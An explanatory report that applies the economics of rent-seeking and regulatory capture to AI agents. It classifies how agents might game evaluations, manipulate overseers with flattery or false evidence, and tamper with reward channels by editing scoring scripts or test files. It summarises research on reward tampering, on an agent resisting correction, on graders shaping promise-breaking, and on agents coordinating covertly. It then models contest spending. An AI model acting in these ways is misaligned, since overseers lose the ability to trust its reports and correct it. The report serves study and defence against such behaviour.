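# Whether capable AI agents would gain resources by capturing their overseers instead of doing the task

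## What rent-seeking and capture mean

Rent-seeking is spending effort to obtain a gain without producing anything of value. A firm is rent-seeking when it lobbies for a tariff on its competitors' goods, but not when it makes the same gain by finding a cheaper way to produce its own goods. Economists developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s to explain what tariffs, licences and monopolies cost a country. Researchers in a related field studied why regulators so often end up serving the industries they regulate.

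AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, face a version of the same choice. An overseer, which can be a person, another model or a program that runs tests, judges their work. That judgement determines what the agent receives, such as a training signal, computing time or a budget, and the path from judgement to reward is the reward channel. An agent can gain by doing its task well, or by influencing the overseer and the channel instead.

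### A rent in trade and a rent in training

Suppose a government lets in only 1,000 foreign radios a year. Each costs $100 abroad and $20 to ship and sell, but the limit makes radios scarce, so each sells for $200. Whoever holds the import licence makes $80 a radio beyond what the work of importing is worth. That $80 is a rent, meaning a reward larger than the recipient's own contribution would justify. The licence is worth $80,000 a year, and a trader who understands this will put effort into getting it.

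The AI counterpart is a high score for work that only looks good. In reinforcement learning, a program scores what the agent does, and the training procedure adjusts the agent's parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, including behaviour the designers never meant to reward. This happens whether or not the agent wants the score or knows that it exists.

For language models, the score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one people would prefer. Its output is the proxy reward. A gold reward is a more trusted score that stands in for true quality. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) define rent as proxy reward that is not supported by gold reward. In one test, they asked models about 300 studies, laws, towns and companies that do not exist, where the honest reply is that the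 model cannot verify the item. A reward model from the Qwen family scored confident made-up answers higher than honest statements of uncertainty, and the models trained against it invented details in 97 to 100 percent of cases.

Those figures are weak evidence on their own, because the same models already invented details in 83 and 95 percent of cases before this training. Comparison with a reward model from the Llama family, which gave no such extra reward to the Qwen model's inventions, is better evidence. Training the same two starting models against it reduced invention to 17 and 30 percent. Neither became very useful, since they left 67 and 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. Both pairs of trained models had drifted towards what their own reward model rewarded.

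### What competing for a privilege costs

Before the 1960s, economists measured the cost of a monopoly by the sales it prevented. They counted the extra money that remaining customers paid as a transfer to the monopolist rather than a loss to society. By this measure, the cost was small. In 1954, Arnold Harberger estimated it at about 0.1 percent of gross national product for the United States, according to Charles Rowley's introduction to Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005).

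In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), Gordon Tullock tried to explain why estimates of the harm from tariffs and monopolies were so small when economists deplored both. He argued that monopoly profit is a prize, and that people use up resources trying to win it. He later gave a numerical example in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003). A firm in a highly competitive industry earns almost nothing, but it would earn $100 without rivals and can eliminate them by investing $99, so it does. Proper accounts then show a profit of only $1, so a statistician looking for monopoly profits finds almost none, even though the firm has spent $99 to secure its monopoly.

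Theft works the same way. The money a burglar takes is a transfer, but the burglar's time and tools produce nothing, and neither do the locks that householders buy to keep burglars out. Tullock counted both sides' spending as part of the loss.

Anne Krueger, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), independently reached much the same theory and named the behaviour. She studied import licences and found that what firms spent money on to get them depended on how officials allotted them. When licences were allotted in proportion to factory capacity, firms had reason to build capacity they did not need. When every applicant got a share, too many small importers entered the trade. When officials used their discretion, firms paid for trips to the capital, hired officials' relatives, or offered bribes. Krueger also noted that few firms specialise in rent-seeking and that most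 people who do it do not see themselves as rent-seekers.

Anne Krueger estimated that rents were a large share of income in both India and Turkey. For India in 1964, she put them at 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income, with about 70 percent coming from import licences. For Turkey in 1968, she had price data on roughly a tenth of imports. These goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and charges, and they sold wholesale for 3,568 million. After allowing wholesalers a 50 percent markup, she valued the licences at about 1,404 million lira, more than two and a half times what the goods had cost on arrival. Imports were 6 percent of national income, so applying that ratio to all imports put the rents at about 15 percent of gross national product.

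These are rough values of the prizes, and Krueger did not observe what anyone spent to win them. In her model, people leave farming for rent-seeking until the two pay equally well on average. The total rent then equals what the rent-seekers would have earned by farming. Without such competition, the rent is not a measure of waste. Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, estimated the cost at 30 to 45 percent of India's gross national product for 1980–81. This large estimate depends on treating the value of rents as equal to the loss.

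Richard Posner made the strongest claim about that step in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, a 1974 working paper that became a journal article in 1975. He argued that competitors spend the entire rent trying to win it. Suppose ten firms have an equal chance at a monopoly worth $1 million. Each is willing to spend $100,000, its expected winnings. The winner looks very profitable, but the ten firms have together spent $1 million, mostly on failed attempts that nobody recorded. In Posner's view, bribery doesn't prevent this loss, because people will spend real resources to be appointed to a post that attracts bribes.

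The claim that competitors spend the full value of the rent needs two assumptions that do not always hold: that anyone can compete for the privilege, and that the cost of competing does not rise as more people do it. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, describe full spending as an assumption of the early papers, and note that Tullock himself later saw much less rent-seeking than the size of the available rents would suggest.

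Economists now study the question through contests. In a contest, rivals spend resources to win a prize, and no one gets the spending back, whoever wins. Dissipation is their total spending as a share of the prize's value, so Posner's claim amounts to dissipation of 100 percent. How far dissipation falls below 100 percent depends largely on the contest success function, the formula that converts the rivals' spending into their chances of winning.

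Tullock wanted to reserve the word "rent-seeking" for the pursuit of privileges that make society poorer, since ordinary competition usually creates wealth even when it ruins the less efficient firm. By the same reasoning, two agents that compete for computing time by doing better work are not rent-seeking. An agent can also collect a rent without competing with anyone. A contractor who bills by the hour, for example, gains when the client cannot see how fast the work goes. Economists call this an agency rent, which an agent gains because its principal, the party it works for, cannot fully observe its behaviour or write a contract that covers it.

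### Capture

Tullock and Krueger mostly took the official who grants the privilege as given. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler asked where the official's rules come from. He argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Cash is often the least attractive, because new firms will enter the industry to share it. Barriers to entry protect the gain by keeping those firms out. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

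Stigler found a clearer example in trucking. In the early 1930s, railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks, and Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations. Trucks that served only one station, and so did not compete with the railway, could carry 14,000 pounds. Across the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where farmers owned more trucks and where trucks threatened railways less because railway hauls were longer. This pattern fits his theory, but it is only a correlation between interests and rules, and he did not observe lobbying directly.

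ProMarket (2021) traces Stigler's explanation of why a small industry would beat a large public to the economist Mancur Olson. A compact group of producers can organise to lobby, finance campaigns and offer jobs to retiring politicians, while consumers are scattered and poorly informed. Later readers have accepted this mechanism more readily than Stigler's claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". Another ProMarket essay lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, and Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports a less absolute version from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which rules that improve safety can still favour large firms over small ones. Stigler had allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey. "Regulatory capture" is now the usual name for his idea, but he never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and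 Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

In AI, capture means that an overseer's decisions serve the agent it oversees. In Stigler's account, industries capture regulators largely through exchange, but campaign money or the promise of a comfortable retirement can't influence a reward model. An AI agent would instead have to change the overseer's conclusions or interfere with what happens to them afterwards. Both differ from exploiting a bad test.

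| Behaviour | What the agent does | Example: a coding agent that must make failing tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Exploits the flaws of an evaluation that it leaves unchanged | Writes code that returns the right answers only for the inputs in the tests |
| Evaluator manipulation | Changes the overseer's judgement by persuasion, flattery or misleading evidence | Convinces the reviewer that a sound test is faulty and should not count |
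| Reward tampering | Alters the reward channel itself | Edits the scoring script so that it records a pass |

AI researchers often use "reward hacking" or "specification gaming" for much of this range and divide it differently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the scoring rule is flawed from cases where the environment is too loosely constrained, but says the boundary is fuzzy. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) does single out reward tampering, meaning manipulation of the reward channel itself. The distinction that matters for capture is whether the agent changes the overseer or the reward channel. By that standard, the invented studies and towns were gaming, because the reward models stayed fixed throughout training, even though Wang and colleagues call their measure of unearned reward a "capture index". If an agent presented the same inventions to a human reviewer who believed them, that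 would be manipulation.

What counts as rent also depends on whether the agent is still in training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes models that learn to exploit a flawed reward during training from models that exploit a flawed task description after release. A released agent may receive no training reward, in which case any rent it gains consists of things like budget, access or further work.

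### Three separate harms

The most visible harm from successful influence is that resources go to the wrong party. The licence holder gains at the expense of people who buy radios, or one agent gets computing time that another had earned. Such a transfer may be unfair, but it does not by itself reduce the total amount of resources.

Waste consists of the resources spent on seeking influence, including those of everyone who tried and failed. It also includes spending on defence, so an overseer's audits count just as a householder's locks do. Wang and colleagues describe the rent in their experiments as mostly a transfer, because gold reward levelled off instead of falling, but this leaves out the waste. In one of their runs, gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600, and once it levelled off, nearly all the further gain in proxy reward was rent. On Tullock's accounting, the computation used in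 those later steps is also waste, because it raised scores without improving the answers.

The remaining harm is that overseers make worse decisions. An evaluation determines the agent's reward, but the overseer also uses it to judge which agent is good. Hillman and Long give an academic example in which students can buy admission or advanced theses. Completing a degree then no longer tracks ability, and employers and others who rely on the degree choose badly. A developer who uses a corrupted score to decide which model to release has the same problem.

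Wasted resources and bad decisions need not rise and fall together. A firm that builds an idle factory to qualify for import licences wastes a great deal without deceiving the official who counts factories. A language model can write a flattering paragraph for a fraction of a cent. If that paragraph persuades an overseer to give a large budget to the weaker agent, almost nothing is wasted on the flattery, but the bad decision may be very expensive. Low dissipation therefore doesn't guarantee that an overseer is choosing well.

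## How to find the contest inside an AI system

The economics of rent-seeking applies to an AI system only where someone gives out something valuable on the basis of a judgement that an agent can affect. Six questions help to find that place:

1. What is the prize? It may be a training score, computing time, a budget, or selection for release.
2. Who awards it? The overseer that judges the work and the program that pays out are often separate.
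3. Who else is competing, and does one agent's gain leave less for the others?
4. What could an agent do to improve its chances without improving its work?
5. What would that cost, and who would pay?
6. Can the agent change the overseer or the reward channel, or can it only respond to them?

People can easily overlook whose resources are spent on influence. Economic models of contests assume that competitors spend their own and stop when extra influence would take more resources than it brings in.

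### Three overseers: a reward model, a human rater and a test script

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the prize was a score from a fixed reward model. At each training step, the language model wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts, and the training algorithm compared each answer's score with the average of the other seven. The same model wrote all eight answers, so no agent lost when one answer beat another, and the setup involved no contest even though it resembles a tournament. The model influenced its score by adding features that the reward model overrated, such as bulleted lists, disclaimers and lists of outside resources. Self-praise was rare, and the researchers found no text addressed to the grader. The experimenters paid for the computing, and the main penalty in the training objective was for drifting from the starting model.

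Human raters can create a real contest. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents each train a language model from the same starting point. Visitors then compared answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one, so only one of the two could win each vote. The longer answer won 72 percent of the decisive votes. A model can seek votes this way just by writing a few more words, although some longer answers were probably also more useful. Flattery or false evidence can also change a rater's mind. If developers train a reward model on that person's ratings, the mistake carries over into later training.

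When a test script grades an agent's code, the prize is a pass. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes passing tests as a proxy for working code, and notes that agents hard-code answers or exploit the tests themselves. The agent usually has no rival, because one agent's pass takes nothing from another. Flattery has no effect on a script, so the answer to the last question depends mostly on file permissions. An agent that can write to the test file can change its overseer with a single edit, but without that access it would first have to find a security flaw.

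### The running example: a scheduler with 1,000 GPU-hours

A compute allocator comes closest to the contests that economists study. Suppose a scheduler, a program that divides up a computing cluster, has 1,000 GPU-hours to award each week. (A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one of the processors that train and run AI models.) Research agents submit written proposals, a language model judge scores them, and the scheduler awards the hours based on the scores. In the simplest version, one agent wins all 1,000 hours, and a stronger proposal makes winning more likely but not certain, because the judge's scores are noisy.

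Each agent also has its own GPU-hours to spend on research or on its proposal, so the prize and the spending are in the same unit. An agent that spends 50 hours on a pilot experiment learns something about its idea even if it loses the award. If it spends them writing thousands of versions of the same proposal and picking the one that a copy of the judge scores highest, the research is no better. Some spending on the proposal helps the scheduler, since a clear plan is easier to judge accurately. Spending is rent-seeking when it raises the score without improving the research or helping the judge assess it.

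*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a working system of this kind called Research City. It has about ten thousand agents, a few hundred of which lead the others. A human announces a call with a budget, and any lead agent in the invited labs can submit a proposal. Three model judges score each proposal separately, one for its method, one for its value and one for its boldness, and the highest-ranked proposals win grants of compute. By the time of the paper, labs had submitted about 150 proposals and won a few tens of grants. Proposals are easy to write, and one small call attracted nearly a hundred. Applicants and judges never exchange messages, which removes one way to influence the judges, but the judges still have to read what the applicants write.

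When compute is limited, agents may compete for a place in the queue rather than for a larger budget. In *RSI Arena*, each agent received 1,000 GPU-hours, and no proposal could have won it more. The ten agents shared a cluster of 64 GPUs, and each could hold up to 16 at a time. Running all ten at that limit would have taken 160 GPUs, so they had to wait in queues. An agent trying to gain an advantage over the others there would have had to influence the queue.

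### Sorting what an agent can do

Once the prize and the overseer are clear, the agent's options for influence fall under gaming, evaluator manipulation and reward tampering.

| Overseer | Gaming | Evaluator manipulation | Reward tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model in training | Adds lists and disclaimers that the model overrates | Little scope while the model is fixed | Alters the scoring code or stored scores |
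| Human rater | Pads answers because raters favour length | Presents invented evidence that the rater believes | Changes the recorded vote |
| Test script | Returns correct answers only for the tested inputs | Supplies a false log for the script to read | Rewrites the script to record a pass |
| Scheduler with a model judge | Submits whichever wording a copy of the judge scores highest | Reports pilot results that never happened | Edits the score or the record of hours awarded |

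It is hard to tell gaming from manipulation when the overseer is a language model, because reading doesn't change its parameters. A useful test is whether the overseer would lower its score if told the truth about the work. If so, the agent has misled it. Otherwise, the fault lies in the overseer's standards, and the agent is gaming them. Wang and colleagues' reward models were largely insensitive to truth, scoring answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion about as highly as answers that did not. The invented studies and towns were gaming by this test too. A model judge is open to manipulation if it would lower a proposal's score when told that the pilot results were false.

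These categories are useful mainly for choosing a remedy. Better criteria reduce gaming, independent evidence makes manipulation harder, and access controls limit tampering. The categories do not rank harm. An agent that breaks into another company's servers to steal a test's answers, then submits them to an unaltered test, has gamed the evaluation, but the break-in may be far more serious than a small edit to a scoring script, which counts as tampering.

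### A formal account of tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when an agent that maximises reward has a reason to tamper. They revised the paper in 2021. Their starting point is the difference between the reward an agent receives and the reward its designers intended:

- observed reward at time *t* = R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>t</sub>)
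- intended reward at time *t* = R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>*</sub>)

Here S<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at time t, Θ<sub>t</sub> is the reward function in use at that time, and Θ<sub>*</sub> is the one the designers intended. An agent can increase its observed reward by doing the task, which improves the state of the world, or by changing Θ<sub>t</sub>.

A causal influence diagram shows these possibilities as paths. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reward-based reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. The path "decision → state of the world → reward" represents the task, while "decision → reward function → reward" represents tampering. An arrow means only that an effect is possible, so a diagram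 can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. The initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects it, but the agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both to +1 and collects everything.

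In a second version, the reward function stays the same and the agent corrupts the information that goes into it. The agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, as if it had taped small pictures to its camera lens, and it earns the most by covering the whole view with them and then walking to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the reward function's inputs. In this report's terms it is evaluator manipulation, because the evidence is false while the scoring rule and the path to reward are intact. Everitt and colleagues also count influence over the feedback that trains a reward function as tampering with the function, even when the agent does this by misleading the person giving the feedback.

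The paper then describes designs that remove the incentive. In one, the agent evaluates every future plan with its current reward function, so it would gain nothing by changing to a more generous one. This can go wrong if the agent foresees that its later actions will follow whatever function is in force at the time, because it then has a reason to protect the current function even from legitimate correction. In the grid world, this agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A variant plans as though the current function will guide all its future actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds. Both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If outsiders could read the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

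Another design treats the user's feedback as evidence about what the user intended, so corrupting the feedback makes it less useful to the agent. But the agent may still seek too much evidence, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. The designer must also specify how feedback relates to intentions, and a mistake there could lead the agent to dismiss a valid correction. A related method uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe course of action.

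Designers could deal with false inputs by basing reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world instead of on the camera image. An agent that has taped up pictures of diamonds still believes there are no diamonds behind them, so it gets no reward. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly, which is hard when the beliefs are patterns of numbers inside a neural network. Designers could also base reward on the full history of actions and observations. In principle this solves the problem whenever some fixed course of action reliably completes the task, but a function that rewarded only that course would be almost as hard to write as the solution itself.

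These results concern idealised agents that plan to maximise reward, and the paper leaves practical algorithms and experiments to later work. None of the designs deals with a reward function that describes the task poorly, so agents could still game the reward. The diagrams are still useful for inspecting a real system. In the GPU-hours example, denying agents write access to the record of awards removes the direct arrow from their actions to that record, until an agent finds a way around the restriction. No permission setting can remove the arrow from the proposal to the judge's opinion, because the judge has to read the proposal.

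### Where the economic comparison fails

The reward model and the test script were not choosing between competitors. One agent facing one evaluator is an agency problem, and so is one model delegating work to another. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defines the resulting loss as the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, show how this gap can arise without any rival. In their model, work has several qualities, the evaluator measures only some of them, and the agent divides a fixed amount of effort among them. The weight the agent gives to each quality is

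- λr + (1 − λ)w for a quality that the evaluator measures
- (1 − λ)w for a quality that it does not measure

where w is the quality's true importance, r is the weight the evaluator gives it, and λ is how far the evaluator, rather than the principal's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose there are two equally important qualities, the evaluator measures only one, w and r are both 1, and λ is one half. The agent then gives weight 1 to the measured quality and 0.5 to the other. If quality rises with the square root of effort, it puts 80 percent of its effort into the measured quality, when an even split would be best.

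In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that agency rents also depend on what other possible agents cannot see. A second agent with the same knowledge should therefore reduce the rent, because the principal can compare the two or switch between them. In a standard contest, by contrast, another competitor usually increases the total spent on winning. Someone who mistakes an agency problem for a contest may keep out competitors who would have reduced the rent.

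Another difference is that a developer can give high training rewards to any number of answers, so rivals don't compete for a fixed prize. There is also no exchange rate between a point of reward and an hour of computing. Posner's argument that competitors spend the full value of a rent therefore doesn't directly apply. The trained model doesn't pay for its training, so it has no break-even point at which it would stop seeking reward, and the developer decides when training ends. Scarcity returns when the developer will release only one of ten candidate models, or when agents compete for the same GPU-hours.

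Economic models also assume that competitors want the prize. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that the common training methods it covers need not produce a system that seeks reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A model may have learned to write long answers because they scored well, yet not seek new ways to raise its score. Wang and Huang's analysis requires only that the model behave as if it were maximising the weights above, whether or not it seeks reward. That may be enough to predict what training will strengthen, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting how a released model will react to an unfamiliar prize.

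There is evidence that training can make models more responsive to their graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. With a late version of o3, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the other copy. With an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so beliefs about the grader affected behaviour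 much more later in training. The experiment does not establish whether the model valued approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, nor does it show that the model would tamper with its grader. But where behaviour depends this strongly on beliefs about the grader, economic predictions about incentives become more credible.

Even an agent that responds to incentives may value a prize at less than its full size. In the first stage of *RSI Arena*, the agent Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after using 19 of its 1,000 GPU-hours, and voters preferred its model to two others whose trainers had used about 1,000 hours each. An agent like that has little reason to compete for more compute, so anyone who values the prize at the full 1,000 hours will overestimate what the agent would spend to win it.

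Firms competing for a licence have separate owners, but research agents may be copies of one model. If the copies care only about a shared result, they have no reason to spend resources on beating each other and may instead combine against the overseer. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations that were meant to work in isolation but found a way to communicate and coordinated. Törnberg also points out that reputation and sanctions work less well when operators can copy or replace an agent. Copying also makes it easier to enter a contest, as the large number of proposals in Research City suggests. A contest with a hundred entrants may therefore have only a few real competitors, in which case counting every entrant as a rival will give the wrong answer.

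The last difference, which favours the designer, is that an AI developer can retrain an agent to care about different things, or run it again with one condition changed. A regulator has to take a firm's aims as given and sees each decision only once. Asaria and colleagues note that no human research funder can rerun a decade with a different share of risk-takers, but the designers of an artificial research community can vary that share and measure the result. In the GPU-hours example, a developer could submit the same research plan with and without flattering language and compare the awards. Developers can therefore directly measure quantities that economists usually have to infer, such as how strongly an agent responds to a larger prize.

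This control has limits. Wang and Huang describe AI behaviour as "perfectly replicable", but that requires the same model, inputs and random choices, which a live contest with changing rivals does not provide. An agent may also notice that it is in an experiment. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 once treated a conflict between its user and its grader as a test and submitted the code the user preferred. If an agent recognises a replay as a test, the replay may show how the agent behaves under observation but little about what it would do to win a real award.

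## How to calculate what will be spent on influence

How much agents spend on influence depends on the size of the award, the number of rivals, and how strongly the decision responds to spending. Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980) combines these in a simple model that most later work on contests starts from. The model fits the scheduler awarding 1,000 GPU-hours much better than it fits a training run, which has no fixed prize.

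### The basic contest

Suppose n agents compete for a prize worth V. Agent i spends x<sub>i</sub> on influence. In Tullock's contest success function, its chance of winning is

- x<sub>i</sub><sup>r</sup> / (x<sub>1</sub><sup>r</sup> + x<sub>2</sub><sup>r</sup> + … + x<sub>n</sub><sup>r</sup>)

where r describes how sharply the judge responds to influence. With r = 1, the contest works like a raffle, and an agent that buys 30 percent of the tickets has a 30 percent chance of winning.

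An agent's expected gain is its chance of winning times V, minus what it spends. It should keep spending while one more GPU-hour adds more than one GPU-hour to its expected winnings, and stop when the two are equal. In calculus terms, that point is where

- V · r · x<sub>i</sub><sup>r−1</sup> · (the sum of x<sub>j</sub><sup>r</sup> over its rivals) / (the sum of x<sub>j</sub><sup>r</sup> over everyone)<sup>2</sup> = 1

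If the agents are identical, they all spend the same amount x. The rivals' sum is then (n − 1)x<sup>r</sup> and the sum over everyone is nx<sup>r</sup>, so the condition shrinks to r(n − 1)V/(n<sup>2</sup>x) = 1. It follows that

- each agent spends r(n − 1)V/n<sup>2</sup>
- all the agents together spend r(n − 1)V/n
- dissipation is r(n − 1)/n

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing its own spending while the others keep to theirs. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, proves that it is the only one when r is no greater than 1. For the scheduler's 1,000 GPU-hours and r = 1, the formulas give these amounts in GPU-hours:

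| Agents | Each agent spends | Total spending | Each agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 5 | 160 | 800 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 10 |

The two-agent row is easy to check. If the rival spends 250 hours, an agent that also spends 250 has an even chance of winning 1,000, for an expected gain of 250. Spending 300 would raise its chance to 54.5 percent but cut its expected gain to 245, and spending 200 would cut it to 244. If neither agent spent anything and the scheduler tossed a coin, each would have the same even chance but an expected gain of 500.

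As rivals join, each agent spends less on influence but total spending grows. Between the first and last rows of the table, each agent's spending falls by almost two-thirds while the total rises by 80 percent. An auditor who watches only one agent could therefore wrongly conclude that total spending is falling.

### What r measures

If one of two agents spends twice as much as the other, its odds of winning are 2<sup>r</sup> to 1. Its chance of winning is 50 percent when r = 0, 59 percent when r = 0.5, 67 percent when r = 1 and 80 percent when r = 2. Total spending rises in proportion to r. Two agents competing for 1,000 GPU-hours spend 250 in total when r = 0.5, 500 when r = 1 and all 1,000 when r = 2.

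A developer can estimate r by taking two equally good research plans, putting twice as much effort into polishing one plan's proposal for the judge, and counting how often that proposal wins over many trials. A win rate near 59 percent would suggest that r is about 0.5.

A judge's r can be low because its scores are erratic, or because they are consistent but the thousandth rewording of a proposal is barely better than the hundredth. Reducing the noise in a judge's scores can therefore attract more flattery, since a judge that rewards flattery every time has a higher r than one that rewards it occasionally. But r measures only the response to influence, and a judge can be very sensitive to the quality of the research while hardly reacting to the wording.

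The formula also rests on assumptions that may not hold for a real judge. Corchón reports a proof by the economist Stergios Skaperdas that the formula follows from certain properties. One is that only the ratio of spending matters, so 20 hours against 10 gives the same odds as 200 against 100. Another is that removing one competitor leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Corchón shows how this second property can fail with a sports league in which one team always beats a particular rival over their two matches but wins the league only half the time, because the other results depend on how a third team plays. If the third team drops out, the first team always wins. A judge that compares proposals in pairs and adds up the results works much like a league, so the formula may fit it badly when there are three or more entrants.

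### When the formula gives more than the prize

At the spending level the formula gives, each agent's expected gain is V(n − r(n − 1))/n<sup>2</sup>. This becomes negative once r exceeds n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two agents, 1.25 for five and about 1.11 for ten. With two agents and r = 3, each agent would spend 750 GPU-hours for an even chance of winning 1,000. Each would lose 250 on average, so it would do better not to compete.

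The calculus gives the wrong answer here because it only shows that an amount is better than nearby amounts. Spending 750 is better than spending 740 or 760, but not better than spending nothing. The agents can't all settle on spending nothing either, because one of them could then win the whole prize by spending a little.

Tullock's tables included cases of overdissipation, in which total spending exceeds the prize. According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), he called these cases "intellectually fascinating" but of little practical help, and turned to cases where total spending stays below the prize. Other economists continued to treat overdissipation as a real prediction.

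Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that it is not. In their solution for two players, each uses a mixed strategy, choosing an amount at random with set probabilities. In one of their examples, the prize is worth three tokens, players spend whole tokens, and r = 3. Each player spends nothing one time in seven, one token three times in seven, and two tokens three times in seven. Against a rival who does this, all three amounts have the same expected gain, so neither player has a reason to change. Total spending averages about 2.57 tokens, or 86 percent of the prize. But in about 18 percent of contests both players spend two tokens, and the total of four exceeds the value of the prize.

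Expected total spending can't exceed the prize in equilibrium, because a player can always spend nothing and lose nothing. Neither player's expected gain is therefore below zero, and the two gains add up to the prize minus expected total spending. Baye and colleagues point out that this limit does not depend on Tullock's formula, as long as one of the two players always wins.

They also found that when r is above 2 and players can spend any amount, average spending equals the whole prize. For two equal agents, dissipation is therefore r/2 until r reaches 2, and 100 percent on average above that. A developer who calculates 150 percent has applied r/2 to an r of 3, where the formula doesn't hold.

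### When the highest spender always wins

As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender always wins and the losers also pay. A judge with no randomness creates nearly the same contest if the agents' research is equally good and more spending always produces a higher score.

Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, worked out what happens. No fixed amount can be an equilibrium, because a rival could win by spending slightly more. Instead, each of n competitors randomises, and the probability that it spends no more than x is

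- (x/V)<sup>1/(n−1)</sup>

An agent that spends x wins only if all n − 1 rivals spend less. The probability of that is the expression above raised to the power n − 1, which is x/V. Its expected winnings are therefore x, so it breaks even on average whatever it spends. Total spending must then average V, which means an all-pay auction produces the full dissipation that Posner described even with only two competitors. Hillman and Samet found that average spending falls below V if competitors dislike risk or if taking part requires a minimum stake.

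With ten agents and 1,000 GPU-hours, each agent spends 100 hours on average, but half the time it spends less than two. Most of the waste comes from a few very large efforts, so an auditor who checks a handful of proposals could easily conclude that hardly any agents are trying to influence the judge.

Spending also varies widely between contests. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, calculated that total spending exceeds the prize in half of two-player all-pay contests. The share falls towards 44 percent as the number of players increases. So if agents spent 1,400 hours in one week competing for 1,000 hours, that would not show that they had miscalculated.

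*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) presents a closely related model that fits an agent that writes many versions of a proposal and submits the best. Competitors pay for each random draw, stop when they choose, and win if their best draw beats everyone else's. In equilibrium, each competitor stops at the first draw that falls in the top nc/V of all possible draws, where n is the number of competitors, c is the cost of a draw, and V is the value of the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 GPU-hours, and it takes one GPU-hour to write a proposal and score it with a copy of the judge. Two agents would each stop at a version in the top 0.2 percent, after 500 attempts on average. Ten agents would each stop at a version in the top 1 percent, after 100 attempts on average. Total spending averages 1,000 GPU-hours in both cases, whatever the distribution of scores.

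This is twice what the raffle model gives for two agents, so that model may badly underestimate spending when agents can privately score unlimited drafts with a faithful copy of the judge. But if each agent is limited to 20 drafts, two agents can't spend more than 40 hours between them, and Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that competitors then keep part of the prize as profit.

### Free entry

So far the number of competing agents has been fixed. Under Posner's assumption of free entry, new agents keep arriving until the next one would expect a net loss. Tullock's model lets us calculate the number of agents at which entry stops.

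Suppose r = 1 and preparing a proposal that qualifies for the award takes ten GPU-hours, apart from any spending on influence. With n agents in the contest, each expects to gain 1,000/n<sup>2</sup> hours before subtracting the preparation time. When ten agents have entered, each expects to gain ten hours, which only covers the preparation, so no more enter. The ten agents use 900 hours on influence and 100 on preparation, which together equal the prize.

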